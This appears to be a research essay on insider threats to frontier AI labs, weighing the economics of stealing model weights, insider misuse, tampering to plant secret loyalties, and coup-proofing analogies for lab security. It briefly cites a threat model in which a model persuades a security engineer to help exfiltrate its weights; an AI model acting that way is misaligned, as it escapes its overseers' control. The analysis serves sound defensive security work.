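The weights are awkward to move. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download, at 1,561 gigabytes. Copying a closed model of that size over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours. RAND (2024) counts size as an advantage for the defender because a large transfer is easier to notice. It also points out that most staff can work with a model through an interface that resists copying, without free access to the weights. Where a lab has set up such interfaces properly, a typical engineer can't steal the model alone, and the formula applies only to the few people who can get round them.

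A thief who took the file in small pieces, at 10 gigabytes a day, would need 156 days to copy all 1,561 gigabytes, and the model would lose much of its value in the meantime.

Running one copy of a model takes less computing power than one might expect. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. According to the chip maker AMD, a single server with eight of its newer chips has enough memory for the model. These figures should roughly apply to Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it is a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

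Running a model for many users is much harder. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A thief who wanted to sell access to millions of people, or to run thousands of copies as researchers, would need a large data centre. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if models come to depend more on the computing power they use while answering, having the weights will matter somewhat less and having the chips will matter more. This would limit a criminal group with a stolen model much more than it would limit a large state.

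The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, which RAND lists as the only requirement besides the weights and computing power. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because more people need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. In a LessWrong discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one contributor guesses that someone with only the weights might need anything from many months of work to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the model was. A more important point in the same discussion is that a thief who can take the weights can probably take some of the code too.

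Even with published weights and instructions, setting up a model of this size takes some skill. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes having to abandon one of two software packages because of a memory fault. An outside hacker might need to recruit help, but an engineer who runs such models for a living could do most of the setup alone. An insider may also learn useful things without copying any file. OpenAI says it has evidence that the engineer accused of placing a recorder there planned to put more devices elsewhere in the building (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

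Finding a buyer may be the hardest part for someone who acts alone and wants money. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but doubts that it would be worth that much when models only a couple of months behind are free. $100 million would exceed every threshold in the table except the $135 million one. An engineer who received only $10 million would still steal if q were 0.1, but not if q were 0.9.

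A buyer would also have to keep its use of the model fairly secret. Banerjee points out in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious service to see whether it was running that model. This should deter companies that sell to the public, but it would do little to deter an intelligence service that used the model only on its own computers.

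### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

Buyers have little reason to pay for a stolen model once a free one matches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up, using a common index of test scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days. Other major releases were between 71 and 175 days behind when their weights became public.

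Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for cyberattacks. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

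Test results conflict on whether open models are furthest behind in cyber. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that did best in AISI's tests. CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February 2026, but its overall capabilities similar to those of one from December 2025. AISI also warns that its own result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

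An insider can gain extra time by stealing a model before its release. Suppose a buyer pays an engineer $2.5 million for every 30 days of lead over free models. If the engineer copies a model at the start of six weeks of internal use, and an open model catches up 64 days after release, the lead is 106 days and the copy is worth $8.8 million. With q at 0.5 and no chance of recovering the copy, the threshold is $7.5 million, so theft pays. If it takes 30 days to find the buyer and get the model running, the value drops to $6.3 million and theft no longer pays. But with q at 0.1, theft pays with a lead of just over 18 days. Rapid progress by open models therefore helps a lab with reasonable detection much more than one with poor detection.

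*AI Security Priorities* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that theft lets an adversary bypass the research behind a model and could erase years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with gaps of two to seven months if the thief only uses the model as a product. It is more plausible if the model speeds up the thief's own research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A rival that used such a model for four months would make as much progress as it used to make in twenty, and would keep those gains after free models had caught up with the stolen one. The multiplier is hypothetical, and the rival would need enough chips for the experiments. Still, the example suggests that the most valuable model to steal is one the public has never heard of, and that Raschka's dates, which cover only public models, understate how far ahead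 such a model may be.

The loss of value also protects the lab's investment better than it protects the public. A group planning one attack may need the model for only a few weeks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A stronger stolen model might produce attacks on software that nobody had begun to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that thieves would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

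### Misuse without a copy

An engineer who only wants to use a model for something harmful may have no reason to steal it. The lab already supplies the chips, code and technical support needed to run it. Controls on outgoing data won't detect this misuse, because the terabytes of model weights stay in the lab and only a short answer, such as the description of a software flaw, has to leave.

The work can also take too little computing to stand out among a frontier lab's experiments. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at public prices. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

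The same formula, v > q(b + r), applies to a single act of misuse if the insider gets what they want before anyone notices. But if the lab has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each harmful session, it has a 64 per cent chance of noticing at least one of twenty, and it can then cut off access. A thief has to escape notice only while copying the model, and can then use it in private any number of times. An insider therefore has more reason to choose misuse for one quick job and theft for a long campaign.

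This makes records of internal use especially valuable. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models and look for unusual patterns, and how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. But logs help only if someone can pick out the malicious requests, which is hard in a lab whose researchers ask models for dangerous material every day as part of safety testing.

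### Why tampering may take several people

One person can damage a training run, as ByteDance alleged its intern did. Giving a model a secret loyalty is harder, because someone has to design the change, get it into the training data or code, and make sure that it survives later training and goes undetected in the lab's tests. At a large lab, different people usually handle these stages, so a tamperer may have to recruit some of them or deceive them all.

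An engineer who has to recruit colleagues faces much of the plotter's problem. If the engineer needs four colleagues, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that all four keep quiet is only 41 per cent, so q is at least 0.59. If a report comes in time, the lab can discard the altered model and the plotters lose what they hoped to gain, as thieves do when a lab recovers a stolen copy. With b at 10 and r at 5, each of the five would need to expect a benefit of more than $21.6 million, compared with $1.5 million for the lone thief with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. A two-person rule for copying weights would create a similar problem for thieves.

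The number of people needed can change. If AI models write the training code and other models check it, an engineer who controls both may no longer need the four colleagues. Delaney et al. want companies to report how much AI-written code goes into their systems without human review.

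## Can pay and career prospects keep engineers loyal?

Pay and career prospects give most engineers a good reason to stay at a lab but a weaker reason not to steal its models. Political scientists developed their theories of bought loyalty to explain open defection, so the theories apply better to engineers who leave than to those who steal in secret and keep their jobs.

### The price of a replaceable supporter

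Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003, explains why some rulers can buy loyalty very cheaply. The selectorate (of size S) is everyone who could become one of the leader's supporters. The winning coalition (of size W) is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

In the simplified version that Gehlbach and colleagues present, the leader has revenue R and pays every member of his coalition the same amount. A challenger also needs W supporters, including at least one of the leader's. He can offer each of them at most R/W. But he cannot promise to keep the people who helped him, because once in power he will pick the W members of the selectorate he likes best. A defector has only a W/S chance of being among them, so the challenger's best offer is worth, on average,

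(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

A leader who pays each supporter R/S is therefore safe, and he keeps R(1 − W/S) for himself.

Suppose R is $10 billion and the leader needs 100 supporters out of 10,000 eligible people. The challenger can promise $100 million each, but a defector has only a 1 per cent chance of collecting it, so the leader has to pay each supporter only $1 million and keeps 99 per cent of the revenue. If only 125 people are eligible, the chance rises to 80 per cent, so the leader has to pay each supporter $80 million and keeps 20 per cent.

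Frontier labs are closer to the second case, because few people have experience training the largest models. Engineers can also get a rival's offer in a contract, which a dictator's supporters cannot. If the rival has to honour the offer, the engineer's chance of being paid is close to 100 per cent, so the current employer may have to match it in full. In selectorate theory, leaders can buy loyalty cheaply partly because no court enforces a challenger's promises.

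Bidding for researchers pushed pay very high in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior roles came with offers that large, and that they were not simply signing bonuses. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta. In August, OpenAI reportedly gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock pay that year at about $1.5 million per employee.

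Even founders switch labs. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab left the start-up, which was less than a year old, and returned to OpenAI.

### Seeing what the others get

The leader in selectorate theory always pays his supporters what he promised. In a 2008 model by the economist Roger Myerson, the leader may break that promise, so his supporters have to judge whether to trust him.

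Gehlbach and colleagues simplify this to a leader who faces two crises and depends on two notables. He survives a crisis if both notables help, survives with probability p if only one does, and falls if neither does. Each notable loses c whenever he helps. If the leader survives both crises, he receives G and each notable receives g. He can also pay the notables wages between the crises. A notable who helps twice loses 2c and gets g back, so he needs a wage of at least 2c − g.

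With c = 3, g = 4 and G = 5, that wage is 2. A leader who pays both notables spends 4 and is left with 1. But if each notable sees only his own wage, the leader can pay one and cheat the other. The cheated notable stops helping, while the other carries on because he doesn't know about the cheating. If p is 0.7, the leader can expect 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 he keeps by paying both. The notables can foresee this, so they won't help him in the first place.

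An institution such as a legislature solves the problem by letting each notable see both wages. They can then agree to abandon the leader if he cheats either of them, so he gains nothing by cheating. In this example the institution makes a difference only when p is between 0.6 and 0.75. A weaker leader needs both notables, so they trust him anyway. A stronger one can count on each notable's help even if he has cheated the other.

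The council in Boix and Svolik's model lets allies check whether there is any money to share, while Myerson's institution lets them check whether the leader has shared it with everyone. Pay scales can help a lab's staff make similar checks. Dario Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because that would break its system of paying people by level. California employers also cannot forbid staff to discuss their pay. But an engineer who can see that colleagues are paid still may not know how the company treats people who leave.

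### Service first, rewards later

Svolik argues in his 2012 book that a ruling party can secure its members' loyalty better than cash can because of when it rewards them. Junior members do dull and demanding work for the party, and senior members get the good posts. A member nearing promotion has already done that work and can collect the benefit only if the regime survives. Gehlbach and colleagues describe the work as a sunk political investment.

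Suppose a party member serves for five years at a loss of 1 a year and then gains 3 a year for five years. Another ruler pays his supporter 1 a year for ten years. Both arrangements are worth 10 in total at the start. The party's hold is strongest in the middle of a career, after five years, when its member still has 15 to come and the other supporter has only 5.

Labs also delay rewards by vesting shares over time. A typical technology company spreads a grant over four years and releases nothing until the first anniversary. An engineer with an $8 million grant would have $6 million unvested after one year, $4 million after two and nothing after four. This is almost the reverse of a party career, since the incentive to stay is greatest at the start. Companies offset this decline with new grants, and OpenAI spread its special awards of August 2025 over two years for the same reason.

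Competition is weakening even the early hold that unvested shares have on new staff. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff must stay for six months before any shares vest. OpenAI had already cut the wait from a year. A rival can also compensate a recruit for the shares left behind, as recruiters in the technology industry often do, whereas nobody outside the party can compensate a Communist official for ten years spent running youth meetings.

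Shares do have one advantage over party posts, because they give employees a stake in the company's value. But that stake is too small to deter much theft. If a theft cut the value of a $500 billion company by 1 per cent, an engineer with $20 million of shares would lose $200,000, while shareholders as a whole would lose $5 billion. Unvested shares can be a stronger deterrent, but only if the lab is likely to catch the thief.

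### The watchmaker's employees

In *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, the economists Rajan and Zingales (2000) study a version of this problem inside firms. They consider an entrepreneur who owns a critical resource, such as an idea or a set of client relationships. Her managers need access to it to do their jobs, but that access also lets them take it and compete with her.

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel after leaving Fairchild Semiconductor, where a scientist in Moore's department had recently discovered a technique that became important to Intel's first products. Amar Bhidé studied a list of young, fast-growing American firms and found that the founders of 71 per cent of them had copied or adapted an idea from a previous job.

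Rajan and Zingales imagine a watchmaker with two employees, Ram and Pietro, to show how a firm's structure affects the temptation to steal its technology. Each person working with her technology produces 1 unit. A thief copies it imperfectly, so each person working with the stolen version produces 0.75 units. The town has room for only one watchmaking business, and the one that produces the most wins.

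If both employees report directly to the watchmaker, neither has learnt to work with the other. A thief would have to compete alone and would lose, producing 0.75 against her 1. If Ram reports to Pietro instead, he can work only with Pietro and will leave with him. Together they produce 1.5 and defeat her. Pietro keeps 1.125 after paying Ram, compared with 0.75 if he stays loyal.

Keeping employees apart protects the watchmaker, but they may then earn too little to make learning her methods worthwhile. Rajan and Zingales suggest two remedies. She can build the hierarchy slowly, starting with one employee who could not defeat her alone. Once he has invested in learning to work with her, he has less to gain by leaving, and she can trust him with a subordinate. Or she can offer employees a chance to buy the business when she retires, as law and consulting partnerships do. The second remedy works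 only in a small group, because each candidate's expected reward over a career is 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. If learning the work costs 1.1, she can have at most ten candidates.

Growth is most dangerous when the resource is an idea or code that all the staff need to know. The loyal staff must then be able to outproduce the newcomers if the newcomers leave with it. If people who steal the resource produce 75 per cent of what they normally would, three loyal people can safely take in four newcomers. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 4,000 two years later, so newcomers outnumbered the remaining earlier staff by at least four to one. By the watchmaker's rule, OpenAI grew far too fast, unless newcomers become loyal within months or few of them get access to anything worth taking. A lab can control the second condition by making engineers wait some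 time before they work directly with the weights.

The theory describes departing founders better than it describes thieves. A group that leaves a lab to compete with it needs colleagues, customers and many chips, and can't take the lab's data centres with it. Someone who sells the weights to a foreign government doesn't need to compete in a market. Pietro's loyalty also depends on his skills being useless without the watchmaker, but the 2025 bids for AI researchers show that their skills are valuable elsewhere.

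Rajan and Zingales also suggest that Silicon Valley's computer firms were smaller than those in Massachusetts partly because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Silicon Valley has since produced several of the largest companies in the world, so the lack of enforcement can't be enough on its own to keep firms small.

A dictator who concentrates resources at the centre gives others more reason to seize it, so he may be safer if he spreads the benefits. A lab can spread its shares widely, but it can't divide up a model's weights in the same way, so the full set is still there to steal in one file, however well the lab pays its staff.

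### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested shares are meant to belong to the employee. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit terms included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that people who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose their vested shares. Vox estimated that a typical employee's vested shares were worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison 2024). Some employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. Business Insider notes that shares often make up most of a technology worker's pay. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

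The agreement even forbade people to acknowledge that it existed. This resembled the case in Myerson's model where each notable sees only his own wage. Current employees could not easily find out how OpenAI treated those who left, so the company could pressure one person at a time without alarming the rest.

The terms lasted less than a week after they became public. Vox published its first report on 17 May. The next day Altman apologised in a post, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published company documents from April 2023 with his signature. The signature made his account harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Altman and other executives answered questions from staff that day, according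 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI also released most of them from their promises not to disparage the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

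If OpenAI never carried out its threat to former employees' shares, nobody can count the people the threat silenced. At least one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's leaders, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to hear their view that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, according to Fortune (2025). They no longer faced the threat to their shares.

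A promise not to criticise a company protects its leaders from criticism by the people who know them best, but does nothing to protect its models, since a thief would avoid drawing attention anyway. Under the leader-threat mapping, OpenAI was using pay its engineers had already earned to weaken a check on management.

### Engineers who already have the money

Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash until the company lets their owners sell, which gave OpenAI another hold over former staff. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its share-sale rules to give current and former employees the same rights. In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

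Cashing out reduces an engineer's fear of dismissal more than it reduces the appeal of a bribe. Suppose two engineers each expect another $8 million from their jobs, but one has $1 million saved and the other has $20 million. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, losing the job would hurt the richer engineer less than a sixth as much as the poorer one, while a $10 million bribe on top of their expected pay would be worth about two-fifths as much to the richer engineer as to the poorer one.

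The threat of legal action, by contrast, grows with an engineer's wealth. The richer engineer has $20 million that a judge could award to the company, and would probably find prison no easier to bear. So the lab comes to rely less on the threat of dismissal and more on the law. Savings also make it easier to defy a chief executive, as vested shares do.

The company that offers the most money doesn't always keep its staff. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. These figures mostly predate Meta's largest offers, and they may reflect differences in growth, reputation or management as well as in pay.

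### Does good treatment reduce insider harm?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tested whether employers can reduce insider harm by treating people well. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "negative incentives", which restrict, watch and punish employees, from "positive incentives", which make them want to act in the organisation's interest. The researchers began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately caused harm. They used public sources to rate each insider's engagement with the job, closeness to colleagues and sense of support from the organisation on a scale from −2 to +2.

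The insiders' sense of support was negative in all three cases, their engagement in two, and their closeness to colleagues in one. Two of them stayed on fairly good terms with their co-workers while they betrayed their employer, so managers may be wrong to feel reassured by a friendly team.

The researchers then surveyed members of a group of insider-threat specialists in August 2016 and received usable answers from 23 organisations, with one respondent for each. Respondents estimated how often colleagues committed computer-related theft and sabotage, how well employees felt the organisation supported them, and how fairly it treated them. Each additional point on the five-point support scale was associated with 1.04 points less misbehaviour (95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). For fairness, the difference was 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.78).

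Both results are statistically significant, but the survey is weak evidence that support prevents theft. Each respondent judged both the treatment of staff and the amount of misbehaviour, so respondents' general opinions of their organisations could have produced the correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that has suffered several thefts may start treating its staff with suspicion. Only 22 per cent of respondents answered every question, and the researchers had to estimate the missing answers statistically. Moore and colleagues caution against applying the result to organisations in general.

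They also built a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees, roughly 150 of them disgruntled. If 0.2 per cent of disgruntled employees attack each year, the organisation suffers about six incidents in twenty years. The number halves if employees become dissatisfied half as often and recover 50 per cent more often. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence that better management would have this effect, but it does give an idea of how much a lab could hope for. Halving the rate lowers the chance of at least one incident in five years from 78 per cent to 53 per cent. A company that can tolerate an occasional theft of customer lists would be pleased with that improvement, but a lab guarding a dangerous model would need other protection as well.

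A later article by Carnegie Mellon researchers, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, argues that the evidence already justifies adopting such practices. It relies on the 2016 survey and a larger body of research about ordinary workplace misbehaviour, which may not apply to a carefully planned theft. Its practical case is stronger, because most insiders who cause harm began as loyal employees, and fair pay, honest feedback and help in a personal crisis are worth having even if they prevent no thefts.

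The article recommends combining these practices with security controls. A company might give employees more say over their work when it starts monitoring them, or offer a confidential grievance procedure alongside penalties for breaking rules. Investigators should look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence of guilt. A follow-up survey found that the specialists who run insider-threat programmes worried that strict controls would damage trust and drive out valued staff. Such departures would hurt a lab that competes for scarce researchers.

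### Motives that money does not reach

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb because he was a communist. A higher salary would not have stopped him. An engineer today might steal a model out of a belief that no single company or country should control it. Such a person may be an excellent colleague who is committed to the work, which makes the danger hard to see. Conviction also leads some people to refuse, for the public's sake, to keep a company's secrets, as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign suggests. A lab that screened out everyone with strong principles would lose many of the people most likely to resist a dishonest chief executive.

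Coercion works even on people who want to stay loyal. If a foreign government threatens an engineer's parents, the most useful thing a lab can offer is someone to report the threat to. An engineer who expects to lose access, and perhaps a career, for reporting it has good reason to keep quiet and comply. A lab that promises to protect the engineer's job and involve the authorities gives them an alternative to complying, although it may still have to remove their access for a while.

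Of the motives for insider attacks, grievance is the one good treatment is most likely to address. A fair hearing might have settled the ByteDance intern's reported complaint about computing resources, though a bonus would not have. Large individual pay deals could make grievances more common, because an engineer who earns $1 million may feel badly treated beside a new colleague who earns $50 million.

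Attachment to the model itself is the least familiar motive. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He published conversations with it and said he had invited a lawyer to represent it. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. No one accused him of copying the weights, but he put what he saw as the model's interests ahead of his employer's interests and his own career. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a more direct danger, in which a model persuades a lead security engineer to help exfiltrate weights.

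Models are now much more engaging to talk to than LaMDA was. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Some engineers are presumably similarly attached to models they have spent months training, and they have more access to the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the models' possible interests. The promise may also improve security slightly, since an engineer who wants to save one of these models from deletion no longer needs to steal a copy.

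## Does setting guards to watch one another work?

Setting guards to watch one another makes a coup more likely to fail, but it doesn't seem to make officers less likely to try. A lab has one advantage over a dictator, because the people who check on its engineers don't need to be able to steal a model themselves. But guards in banks, nuclear sites and palaces have sometimes failed together, and a lab that assumes its guards will fail independently will overestimate its safety.

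### Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Three succeeded in Syria in 1949 alone. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who seized power there in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were still in office when Quinlivan published his study in 1999. Quinlivan attributes their staying in power to five measures that the Saudi royal family also used.

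The rulers gave the posts most useful in a coup to people tied to them by family, tribe or religion, and applied looser standards elsewhere. Such groups are usually too small to fill every post. Asad's fellow Alawites, a religious minority, were about 12 per cent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered fewer than 14 per 1,000 Syrians, whereas a state facing serious internal conflict may need 20 security personnel per 1,000 people.

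They also built parallel armies. A parallel army must be able to fight disloyal troops around the capital, though not necessarily to win a civil war, so it needs weapons like the regular army's and its own line of command to the ruler. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and placed National Guard garrisons between those troops and the capital.

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling party, nearly succeeded in a coup, although his plot was badly organised and had little political support. He was the regime's only security chief, so no rival agency was watching him. The regime learnt the danger of relying on one agency, and afterwards it had several with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another.

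The remaining measures were funding for all these forces and training for the regular army. Quinlivan argues that training helps prevent coups because skilled officers have a better idea of how much force a coup requires. They want more units on their side before they move, so they have to approach more people, and each extra message gives the security agencies another chance to find out.

A guard can also become the threat. Asad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defence Companies, which protected the regime from the army and were the largest force in Damascus. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Asad was lucky to have several guards to choose from, and he reportedly brought in other special units to face the Defence Companies. The stand-off lasted from late February until the end of March 1984, when the brothers met and Rifaat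 gave way. Asad then cut the Defence Companies down to an ordinary division, and Rifaat went into exile.

Saddam's Republican Guard grew from one brigade in 1980 to 28 during the war with Iran, far too many to fill with men from his own circle. After the Gulf War he added another layer of guards, the Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the Republican Guard.

Quinlivan picked three regimes that had survived, so his study can't show how often rulers who took the same measures fell anyway.

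### Failed coups and new attempts

Erica De Bruin set out to correct this by studying failures as well as successes. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book). The dataset records who supervised each force, who served in it, what weapons it had and where it was stationed. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with other forces.

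Counterbalancing could work by making it harder for plotters to bring different forces into a single plot, or by giving some soldiers a reason to fight back. De Bruin compared these explanations in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), using the cross-country data and sixteen case studies, and found that resistance mattered most. She also found that rulers with counterweights did not face fewer coup attempts, and that the odds of an attempt went up in the year after a ruler created a new force.

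The likely reason is that officers who resent seeing money and prestige go to a rival force may attempt a coup. Some attempts also become bloodier, since a coup that meets armed resistance can turn into a civil war.

Whether a new guard makes a ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coup attempts and how much it raises the chance of one. Suppose a ruler faces a 5 per cent chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so his annual risk of being overthrown is 2.5 per cent. If a new guard cuts the success rate to one in three but doubles the chance of an attempt, his risk rises to 3.3 per cent. If the chance of an attempt rises only to 6 per cent, his risk falls to 2 per cent.

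Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, is more sceptical. He studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, which includes all three of Quinlivan's countries. Coups became rarer over the period, but an incumbent's risk of falling to one stayed constant during his time in office, even in coup-proofed regimes. A constant risk of 3 per cent a year, for example, would give a ruler a 46 per cent chance of losing power in a coup within twenty years.

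We can't infer from Albrecht's result what the risk would have been without coup-proofing, and he accepts that sophisticated measures end series of coups and give rulers more time. Powell (2017) cites several studies, including work by Quinlivan and De Bruin, as evidence that coup-proofing makes coups less likely. They may disagree partly because they count different things, since De Bruin finds an effect on successful coups but none on attempts. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would like to see whether her results on coup success hold up with other measures of counterbalancing.

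The evidence that counterweights help to defeat a coup is therefore better than the evidence that they deter one. That is a problem for a lab worried about theft, because colleagues can't resist a theft once the copy has left the building, whereas loyal soldiers can retake a radio station hours after a coup has begun. Colleagues have more time to resist tampering, because training a model takes weeks or months, or to resist a chief executive who needs their work. So the protection that De Bruin finds most effective in regimes carries over better to the leader-threat mapping than to the staff-threat mapping.

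The timing of plots may carry over as well. Albrecht found that plotters strike either soon after a change of ruler or when a ruler has stayed so long that he is a lame duck. At a lab, the equivalent might be a merger, a round of dismissals or a fight over who runs the company. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 per cent of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

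### The cost of guarding the palace

Coup-proofing hurt Syria in its 1973 war with Israel. Shortly before the war, the Soviet Union supplied Egypt and Syria with several hundred new T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave its tanks to the Republican Guard and two divisions that it held in reserve, so the troops who made the first assault had a careful plan and the advantage of surprise, but older equipment. The guard then lost much of its tank force in a single attack on the third day.

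Separate chains of command also make it harder to use an army as a whole. Iraq's then chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Powell adds that a coup-proofing force causes the most trouble when the ruler is afraid to send it away from the capital. De Bruin mentions books by Caitlin Talmadge and Sheena Chestnut Greitens on the harm coup-proofing does on the battlefield and to civilians, whom these security forces have more reason to repress.

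A lab's equivalent of military power is the speed of its research. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working on the strongest protection for AI models, said in the talk *Security* that the extreme separation of information usual in US government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much. She also said that government clearances take too long for the industry.

### From palace guards to access controls

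A lab's closest equivalent to a parallel army is a security team that does not report to the heads of research. A force meant to fight the army, like the Defence Companies, needs tanks and can use them against the ruler, whereas someone who reviews records of access to a model doesn't need to be able to copy it. A lab can therefore add watchers without adding potential thieves, provided it keeps access to the records separate from access to the model.

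At AI labs, logging takes the place of overlapping agencies, because several people can examine the same record of who used a model and when, even long after the event. Iraq's experience with Kzar suggests that no single person should control both the records and the investigations. Bunn and Sagan recount that Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under suspicion. They conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close monitoring.

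Compartments, which limit each person to the information and systems needed for one project, partly serve the same purpose as keeping the regular army near the border. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff had to check whether colleagues belonged to a secret project before discussing it with them. Compartments limit what one disloyal engineer can take, but they also limit what a loyal engineer can notice about the leaders, as does cutting the number of people with access.

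Dictators also move officers around. Risa Brooks writes that regular rotations and purges in Iraq left few officers in place long enough to think about a coup, let alone organise one. A lab could rotate the people who approve sensitive requests, so that an engineer can't spend years cultivating one of them. Rotating researchers would be much more disruptive, because they would have to keep learning new systems.

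Vetting replaces the family and tribal ties that dictators rely on. A US company generally can't choose its engineers by ethnicity or religion, and would lose many of its best people if it did, but it can check a person's record, finances and outside interests. Such checks can miss people who change after they are hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear site and had his managers' trust when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

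A two-person rule works by the same logic as Quinlivan's well-trained officers. It forces a would-be thief to involve someone else, who might report them. De Bruin found that obstacles to coordination do little to stop coups, but that may not be strong evidence against the two-person rule. Officers can start a coup with whatever units will follow them, whereas a well-built system will reject a request that lacks a second approval.

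### What the labs promise

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who make a modest, opportunistic effort, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations.

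This puts a disgruntled engineer at level 3, but an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service could be at level 4 or 5. The levels also rest more on knowledge of hacking than of insiders. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for the report specialized in insider threats.

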